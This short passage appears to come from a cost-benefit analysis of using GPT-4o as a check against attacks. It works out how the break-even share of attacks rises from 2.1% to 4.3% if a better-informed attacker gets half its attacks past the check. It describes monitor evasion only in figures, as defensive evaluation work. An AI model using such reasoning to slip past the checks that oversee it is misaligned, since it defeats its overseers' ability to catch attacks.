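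The break-even share should then use the new attacked rate. If a better-informed attacker got half of the attacks past GPT-4o's check, the break-even share would rise from 2.1% to 4.3%, with both kinds of error weighted equally. If the attacks succeeded as often as they did without the check, the check would have almost no benefit to offset its extra false rejects.
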